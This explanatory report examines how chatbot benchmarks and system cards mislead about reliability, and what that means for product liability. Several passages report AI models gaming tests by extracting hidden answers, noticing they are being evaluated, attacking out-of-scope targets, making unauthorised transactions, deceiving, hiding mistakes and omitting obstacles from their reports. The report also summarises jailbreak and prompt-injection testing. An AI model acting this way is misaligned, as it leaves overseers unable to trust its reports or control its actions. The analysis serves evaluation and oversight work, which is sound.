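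OpenAI would have trouble filtering these items out of its training data even if it tried. Researchers who test robustness add typos and extra sentences to questions, so they no longer match the published text. The problem is worse for unpublished exams, because once a team types its private questions into the app, OpenAI may be the only other organisation that has them.

The 4.7 million figure is rough, because when a paper didn't mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed its researchers had sent the whole dataset. More importantly, they counted the data OpenAI was free to train on, and nobody outside the company knows what it used. They cite one case where ChatGPT improved on a test after researchers exposed it to the questions, but an update can improve a model for many other reasons.

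### Right answers to corrupted questions

Ye, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs*, found possible contamination while testing robustness. They turned 39,253 questions from 12 public datasets into multiple-choice items and sent them to gpt-3.5-turbo, then the API counterpart of ChatGPT. Next, they inserted, deleted or replaced words in the passage accompanying each question, or in the question itself if it had no passage. Deleting words raised the error rate from 40% to 62%, so the text usually mattered. But the model still answered some questions correctly with the whole passage corrupted or removed, and they concluded that it had probably memorised these examples.

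They also proposed a measure of this, the Relative Training Index. For each question x, r_x is the smallest share of words, in steps of a tenth, that they had to attack before the model changed its answer. The index for a dataset D is the average:

R_D = E_(x∈D) [r_x]

A high index would suggest that the model had trained on the dataset.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Creak | True-or-false claims about common knowledge | 0.67 |
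| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions with supporting facts | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.40 |
| bAbI, task 15 | Deductions from a short invented story | 0.24 |
| AQuA | Algebra | 0.18 |

A simpler explanation for this ranking than memorisation is that some questions can be answered without the supplied text. One StrategyQA question is whether Antarctica is a good location for Groundhog Day, and it comes with four facts about groundhogs and Antarctic sunlight. Most adults could answer it without those facts. A bAbI question about what an invented character is afraid of can't be answered without the story. The bAbI stories score low even though they have been public since 2015, long enough to enter the training data. The index also counts every unchanged answer, right or wrong, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get the highest possible value.

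The corrupted questions are therefore weak evidence of contamination, but they are good evidence that some questions don't test reading, because a model can answer them without the passage. A law firm that wants ChatGPT to summarise contracts should ignore scores on such questions, whether or not the model has memorised them.

### The app and the API disagree

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large controlled comparison of apps and APIs. Between March and May 2026, the Stanford team sent identical prompts to the app and API versions of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used nine benchmarks and asked every question five times, each time in a fresh chat with memory off. Their software waited until all the sessions were ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of one another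 so that an update could not affect only the app or only the API.

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and two runs of the same question agreed 2.1 points more often. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly through the API would give about a third more wrong answers if its accuracy fell by 3.4 points. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. A customer who upgrades because of published API scores may therefore get roughly the accuracy published for the older model.

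The team tried to make the API behave like the app by adding copies of the hidden system prompts that circulate online and by varying the temperature and the amount of reasoning. These changes sometimes shifted the results but did not reliably make them match the app's, so a developer can't simply convert an API score into an app score.

The comparison has limits. OpenAI doesn't reveal exactly which model version the app uses, so Wang and colleagues had to match models by name and documentation. They turned off web search in ChatGPT, although search is one of the app's main advantages on factual questions. They used Enterprise accounts, so the results don't cover free users. To save time, they tested 858 especially informative items instead of the full suite of 28,659, so the gap on the full suite may differ.

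The API doesn't always give better results than the app. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o responded much better to delusional users in the app. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) examined how far chatbots endorse pseudo-science. In that study, Gemini 3 Pro scored a claim at 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web, while GPT-4.1 gave lower scores on the web than through the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models gave less hostile answers to personality questionnaires through the API, although one might expect the apps to have stronger safety restrictions. Questionnaires designed for people are a doubtful way to study a chatbot, but these results add to the evidence that models behave differently through the API and in the apps.

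What users get also depends on their subscription plan and settings. Free users get Luna, so a score for GPT-6 Astra doesn't apply to them. OpenAI's ExploitBench results don't apply to ordinary Astra customers either, because OpenAI ran the test with a special form of access called Daybreak Blue. More reasoning doesn't always help. Typos reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more with reasoning on than with it off, though the difference may be due to chance.

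### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, was for years the standard measure of a chatbot's knowledge. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues had experts recheck several thousand of its questions and estimated that about 6.5% contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or a question with two defensible answers. In virology they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. If the key is wrong on 6% of questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. A score of 97% would be a bad sign, because the model would have to reproduce some of the key's mistakes.

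Grading errors matter most when the product is good. Let f be the true failure rate, m the share of failures that the grader misses, and w the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. The tester will record a failure rate of

f · (1 − m) + (1 − f) · w

If f is 1%, m is 10% and w is 2%, the recorded failure rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. More than two thirds of the recorded failures are mistakes by the grader. The same grader would distort the result only slightly for a model that fails 40% of the time.

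Wang and colleagues checked their automatic grader by hand and agreed with it on 98.7% of 1,280 items. That is accurate enough to detect a gap of 3.4 points, particularly because the same grader marked both sides of the comparison. However, on every benchmark except one, they reviewed only answers that the grader had marked wrong or couldn't read, so they would have missed wrong answers that it had accepted.

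Grading models have biases of their own. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two replies, then swapped their order and asked again. It gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and when the verdict changed, it usually favoured whichever reply came first. GPT-4 also seemed to prefer its own replies, though the data were too limited to be sure. Leaving ties aside, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 81% of the time. When experts disagree this often, a small difference in score depends partly on whom the tester hired. A more serious example is the ChatGPT Health study, where doctors disagreed about the asthma patient and most of the headline failure rate depended on who was right.

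Even when a program grades code by running it, a model can sometimes pass without doing the task. The independent evaluation group METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model obtained information about a hidden test suite in one task and extracted source code containing the expected answer in another. METR (2026) detected such cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and warns that the result depends heavily on how it detects and counts these attempts. A customer has a similar problem if an agent makes a failing check pass by editing the check.

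Testers also make ordinary mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. OpenAI deserves credit for recording the change, but anyone who had copied the old scores into a comparison would have had to notice the correction in order to fix them.

### Sixty-eight out of sixty-eight

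*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested whether models can apply rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required, unless B applies, unless C overrides B". One set of 68 scenarios used an invented law on certifying spacecraft. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right.

A model with a failure rate of 4.3% still has a 5% chance of getting all 68 independent scenarios right (0.957^68 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of about 4%. For an office that handles 1,000 applications a year, a 4.3% failure rate could mean 43 wrong decisions.

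The limit is higher if the scenarios are related. Suppose they come in groups of m variations on one legal situation, and r measures how strongly results within a group go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The effective number of scenarios is then

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

With groups of four and r at 0.5, 68 scenarios give as much information as about 27 independent ones, and a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. At r = 1, they are equivalent to 17, and the limit is 16%. These values are only illustrations, but the results suggest some grouping. Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of the 68 wrong, and when Simpson and colleagues ran those seven ten times each, it failed all 70 attempts. They describe repeated failures on scenarios about an exemption for veterans. Scenarios that depend on the same exemption will tend to be passed or failed together,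 because they all require the model to handle that exemption.

Repeating the same scenarios doesn't solve this. Even if GPT-5.4 passed all 68 scenarios ten times, the results would provide almost no evidence about how it handles a 69th scenario with a new kind of exception.

All three researchers work for Aethis, which sells a competing program that applies rules after a language model has translated them into formal logic. That program agreed with the answer key on all 225 scenarios in the study. This result is less impressive because the key consists of formal rules of the same sort, which a program that executes rules exactly should match. GPT-5.4's perfect score is more believable because it goes against the company's interest.

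Simpson and colleagues argue that a perfect score is of little use to a regulated business if the model can change without notice. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's score on a set of 58 insurance scenarios rose from 96.6% to 100%, though the model's name stayed the same. That difference is only two scenarios and could easily be chance. Their evidence from Claude is stronger, because its error rate on the spacecraft set fell from 10% to 1.5% in the same period, and it had failed the newly passed scenarios every time before.

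Many tests of ChatGPT have been far smaller. Balloccu and colleagues found that researchers often used only 10 to 50 examples, and they estimate that with ten examples, a gap between two models has to exceed 30 points to be statistically significant. Even that understates the gap needed under Fisher's exact test, which they name. If one model gets five of ten questions right, the other has to get all ten right for the difference to be significant.

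### A model that detects the test

OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. OpenAI calls this evaluation awareness. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the GPT-6.2 system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

| Situation | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Replays of real coding tasks from inside OpenAI | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
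| Staged tests of deception and sabotage, very high reasoning | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| The same staged tests, maximum reasoning | 50.6% | not reported |

The staged tests came from the evaluation company Apollo Research. It concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days. OpenAI writes that testers can treat such results much like contaminated ones.

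These percentages don't show that Astra behaves well only when it detects a test. On the replayed coding tasks, Astra took 53% fewer seriously inappropriate actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Test awareness that appears in the written reasoning therefore can't explain the improvement. Unwritten awareness still might, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did. Mowshowitz predicts that future versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course, and nobody can refute that by reading the models' reasoning.

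Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often reasoned, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. The institute can't yet say whether this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger.

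For most ChatGPT users, the problem affects only certain kinds of test. Recognising a geography quiz won't help a model name the capital of Peru if it hasn't learned it. But awareness could affect how carefully the model works, whether it reports that a file was missing, or whether it refuses a dangerous request. I would therefore trust scores for factual accuracy more than scores for honesty or restraint. The awareness figures also come from Astra working as an agent or in staged scenarios, and they don't show how often Luna treats a free user's question about a rash as a test.

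### In defence of benchmarks

People who build benchmarks could reply that hardly any benchmarks are presented as measures of reliability. They are used to compare models, and many errors cancel out in a comparison. A wrong answer key lowers every good model's score by about the same amount, and a strict grader is strict with all of them. Benchmarks also cost far less than expert grading. A fixed suite gives early warning too, because a ten-point drop in a new version means something has changed, even if the score never measured anything a customer cares about.

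This defence is mostly right, but some of the errors don't cancel out. One model may have been trained on the test questions when another wasn't, and a grading model may favour its own company's style. Wang and colleagues found that even the ranking of systems could change between the API and the app. A lead of one or two points on a public benchmark is therefore a poor reason to choose a product, though such errors are less likely to account for a lead of 20 points.

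A bad score is also more informative than a good one, because contamination can only help a model and test awareness will probably help more often than it hurts. If a model fails a fifth of a set of ordinary questions despite these possible advantages, and the answer key is sound, a buyer has good reason not to rely on it for similar questions. Trusting a model because of a good score requires all the premises to hold.

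### Repairs

Keeping the questions private protects against contamination, as long as the testers also keep them out of the consumer app. Publishing a sample lets outsiders check part of the answer key. Testers should replace the private questions from time to time.

Error bars are easy to compute, and they should reflect the number of independent situations rather than the number of prompts. Testers who make many comparisons also need to correct for how many they make. Wang and colleagues compared the app and the API on 63 combinations of system and benchmark. Even if no real differences existed, about three of these would have looked significant at the usual 5% level, so the team applied a stricter threshold.

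Preregistration means publishing the question, sample size and scoring rule before running the test, so that nobody can pick the most striking result afterwards. The experience of Simpson and colleagues supports this practice. Early versions of their study reported that the amount of reasoning affected how well a model handled the insurance rules. The effect disappeared when they tested it again, and they withdrew the finding and preregistered a new test with a sample of 66.

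Reporting the version is easy, yet only 29 of the 70 peer-reviewed papers and 33 of the 142 preprints in Balloccu and colleagues' review did so. Newer checklists require more detail. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) follows one that requires researchers to state whether they used an app, an API or a local copy, the exact API name and version, and whether each question started a new conversation. For ChatGPT, the list should also include the plan, the date, the reasoning setting and whether memory and search were on. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a later result contradicts the first or describes a different product.

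Sampling from real use helps most, because it makes the questions realistic and gives the model fewer signs of a test. OpenAI did this by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had the new model, Astra, write that step, while another model simulated the tools. When a grading model was asked which of two versions was real, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would be no better than chance. Astra took a seriously inappropriate action in 34 of the tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's engineers are not typical customers, and the company warns against reading the results as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Researchers elsewhere don't have such logs. They could ask users to donate their conversations, but people who agree may not ask ChatGPT the same things as people who refuse.

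## The seller's own tests, product standards and liability

OpenAI has conversation logs that outside researchers lack, and uses some of them to test new models before release. It publishes many of the results in system cards, but it does not design the cards to show customers how often ChatGPT fails at ordinary requests.

### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages of checks. OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment during research, tests its alignment and watches it closely while staff use it, and adds protections against misuse after public release. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and only some staff could use it as a coding agent at first.

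A seller may also release a model to customers in stages, which limits the damage from faults that its tests missed. OpenAI does not always choose the pace itself. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer, out of concern about security rather than wrong answers.

Many of OpenAI's tests come from real conversations. Its Production Benchmarks use difficult cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and a grader checks whether the new model's replies break the company's safety policies. OpenAI runs the model without the app's filters for these tests, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

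The system card for the August 2026 update of ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), is more useful to ordinary customers than most. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use it. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced on three measures. It broke the rules on gore and sexual content more often, although OpenAI adds a filter for graphic sexual material in the app. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke the safety policies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%.

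OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the model on real users, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The decision is defensible because the simulated users were deliberately difficult and the real ones better represented normal use. But a trial with real users had also failed to reveal the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

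### Two meanings of "robust"

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust than its predecessors", meaning that it is better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something forbidden. The robustness chapter of OpenAI's full system card covers only jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for the models that most people use, covers the same topics under that heading.

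Astra improved a lot at resisting hidden instructions. In OpenAI's automated tests, it resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that had worked in its public contests or resembled ones that had. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attackers' estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results matter to anyone whose agent reads emails from strangers, but they don't measure how well Astra handles a customer's typing errors.

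| Property | What OpenAI publishes for GPT-6 Astra | What a customer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Results on conversations in which users had flagged an error | The error rate in typical conversations |
| Robustness | Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection | Accuracy lost to typos, paraphrases and unfamiliar layouts |
| Consistency | The worst result over repeated attacks | The share of ordinary questions answered correctly every time |
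| Unwanted actions | Rates in office tasks designed to cause mistakes | Rates in typical office tasks |

OpenAI already has a suitable method, as the entry on consistency shows. In its repeated jailbreak tests, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, the same strict rule as pass^k. OpenAI could apply this rule to questions about tax or medication. In OpenAI's defence, system cards are safety documents, and a jailbreak can do more harm than a misread typo. The company may also measure the missing quantities without publishing them.

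Of OpenAI's tests, those for unwanted actions most closely resemble real use of the product. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of tests, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI added its standard rules on when to ask the user for approval, Astra's rate fell to 3.0% and Sol's to 8.0%. Even with those rules, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of the relevant tests. The "dots" that can now shop for subscribers run on Astra, although the tests were adversarial and the user has to approve each purchase.

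OpenAI has become more careful about what it concludes from such results. Six days after publishing Astra's card, it added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It has also begun to report failures that occur outside the tests. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases in which models hid mistakes or made up data, along with OpenAI's plan for reporting such incidents in future.

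### The shelved model

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026, but on September 28, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions.

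The decision had a commercial cost. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Greater independence would also have made its faults more dangerous, since a user who leaves an agent alone for hours has fewer chances to notice that it has exceeded its instructions.

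The case shows that test results can stop a product at OpenAI, which had promised after the GPT-4o episode to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It doesn't show how bad the results must be. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 after finding that it went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol although, as Mowshowitz notes, they were more likely to leave obstacles out of their reports and had become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI partly offset the jailbreak problem by making the models refuse more high-risk requests. A worse score is therefore one consideration among several, and outsiders can't judge whether the company applies its standard evenly without the scores and a published pass mark.

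The faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra also concerned honesty and obedience. The episode doesn't suggest that OpenAI would shelve a model because its accuracy fell five points on misspelled questions.

On the day of the confirmation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing large training runs. A safety case, used in aviation and nuclear power, is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard. The proposal concerns the dangers of training, but a similar document for ChatGPT would help buyers because it would have to state the conditions of use and the failure rate that OpenAI considers acceptable.

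### Advertising and small print

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 as "a new standard for professional work" and advertised outputs "that match industry standards". It also quoted an executive at Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, saying that GPT-6 Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does".

In its terms of use, OpenAI tells customers not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice, and to check its accuracy before using it. A notice below the chat box also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and, in its general terms, limits its liability to $100 or the customer's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 under the contract, whatever the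 loss. The European terms are more generous to customers because consumer law there restricts such clauses.

ChatGPT's advertising and its warning can both be true, since the service can often produce professional work and sometimes get it badly wrong. But the warning gives users little protection because it appears under every answer, so it doesn't help them decide what to check. Checking everything would take up most of the time ChatGPT saves. A warning about a specific detail, such as a particular drug dose, would help more. The advertising is also hard to reconcile with independent evidence, such as Epoch AI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet its standard for employees on any task.

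### ISO/IEC 25059

Buyers who want a neutral definition of quality can use ISO/IEC 25059, a voluntary standard that two international standards bodies published in 2023. It adapts an older software quality model to AI systems, including chatbots. The standard treats robustness as part of reliability and defines it as how well a system maintains its correctness under any circumstances. It also covers whether users can control the system and whether an operator can intervene before it does harm.

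The standard is useful as a checklist for a contract, but it sets no pass mark, and nobody can test a chatbot under "any circumstances". A hospital's contract could require, for example, that a chatbot lose no more than two points of accuracy when one word in ten contains a typo, and that the supplier repeat the test after every update. A large customer might be able to negotiate such terms, but a person on the Free plan has to accept OpenAI's.

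### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and resist attempts to manipulate them.

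These duties mostly don't apply to ChatGPT as a general assistant, because a system's classification depends largely on the purpose for which a company offers it. The list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants and scoring people's creditworthiness, but not answering general questions. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's API, the tool is high-risk and the firm has to meet Article 15. A company that repurposes a general chatbot for a high-risk use can acquire the same duties.

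That firm would find it hard to declare the required accuracy figure because the tool's main component belongs to another company. If the firm used the chat-latest alias instead of a dated snapshot, OpenAI could change the model and make the figure obsolete overnight.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These cover documentation and, for the most powerful models, testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents. They don't require ChatGPT to reach any particular accuracy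 on everyday questions.

### Product or service

If ChatGPT harms someone, their legal claim may depend on whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product or a service. In most American states, the seller of a defective product is liable for injuries it causes, even if the seller was careful. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider failed to take reasonable care.

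Plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is a product because OpenAI designs it once and distributes it to the mass market. They point to design choices OpenAI could have made differently, such as how readily the chatbot agrees with users or what happens when a conversation turns to suicide. The opposing argument is that ChatGPT supplies words, and that product liability law doesn't cover ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. But the judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might count as a product too.

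ChatGPT resembles both an encyclopedia and a software tool. In a May 2025 decision about a rival chatbot, Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed this distinction. It would be hard to apply to some of ChatGPT's failures. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design and a single wrong date looks like content, but flattery could count as either, because it appears in the words and comes from a training reward that OpenAI chose.

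OpenAI often responds to lawsuits by disputing its responsibility for the harm. In its answer to the first wrongful-death suit, over a 16-year-old's suicide, it argued that the teenager had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

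A Florida pastor's suit is closer to the accuracy tests. He alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Many of the private suits are now part of one coordinated proceeding in California. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that it was still an open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

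The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and because the journalist had not believed the claim. The court also rejected the idea that releasing a chatbot that can make errors is negligent in itself. The warnings might protect OpenAI less if a reader had trusted the answer and been harmed.

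### The states' suits

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also allege that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", citing dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice among their examples. They accuse the company of hurrying from one model to the next with too little safety testing.

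A claim about misleading advertising depends on what "reliable" means to an ordinary customer, regardless of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI can point to the warning below every chat, and the states can answer that a general warning doesn't cancel a specific promise.

### The new European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Member states have to put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, so lawyers may argue about whether a new model makes ChatGPT a new product. Under the directive, the maker can't use its terms of use to escape liability, and it remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce.

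The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a saver who broke the British ISA limit on ChatGPT's advice would have no claim under such a law.

The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. The EU's top court reached a similar conclusion in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. OpenAI could argue that the same reasoning covers a wrong medical answer from ChatGPT. The injured person could reply that ChatGPT generates its advice rather than printing what somebody wrote, and that a program that generates dangerous advice is malfunctioning. European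 courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

### Test results as evidence

Tests can help a plaintiff show that a safer design was possible. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, found far less harmful behaviour in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o in the same 14 conversations. OpenAI could reply that the method that made GPT-5 safer did not exist when it released GPT-4o.

System cards can also prove that the company knew about a weakness. A lawyer for someone harmed after August 2026 could cite the threefold rise in rule-breaking messages about self-harm. That legal risk gives OpenAI a reason to publish less. The European directive partly counters this by letting judges order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and presume a defect if it refuses.

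A failure rate cannot prove what happened to one person. Even if a model gives unsafe advice in 2% of certain conversations, the plaintiff still has to show that it did so in their conversation and that the advice caused the injury. The chat log is better evidence of that than any benchmark. Rerunning the conversation would show only how the model tends to respond, and OpenAI will probably have retired the version the plaintiff used by the time of a trial.

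The states' claim about reliability needs different evidence, namely a fair sample of ordinary conversations graded by independent experts. OpenAI holds those conversations, and a court may be able to order it to produce them. If the states instead cite audits with questions designed to provoke errors, OpenAI can object that customers rarely ask such questions. The states can make the same objection if OpenAI cites high benchmark scores.
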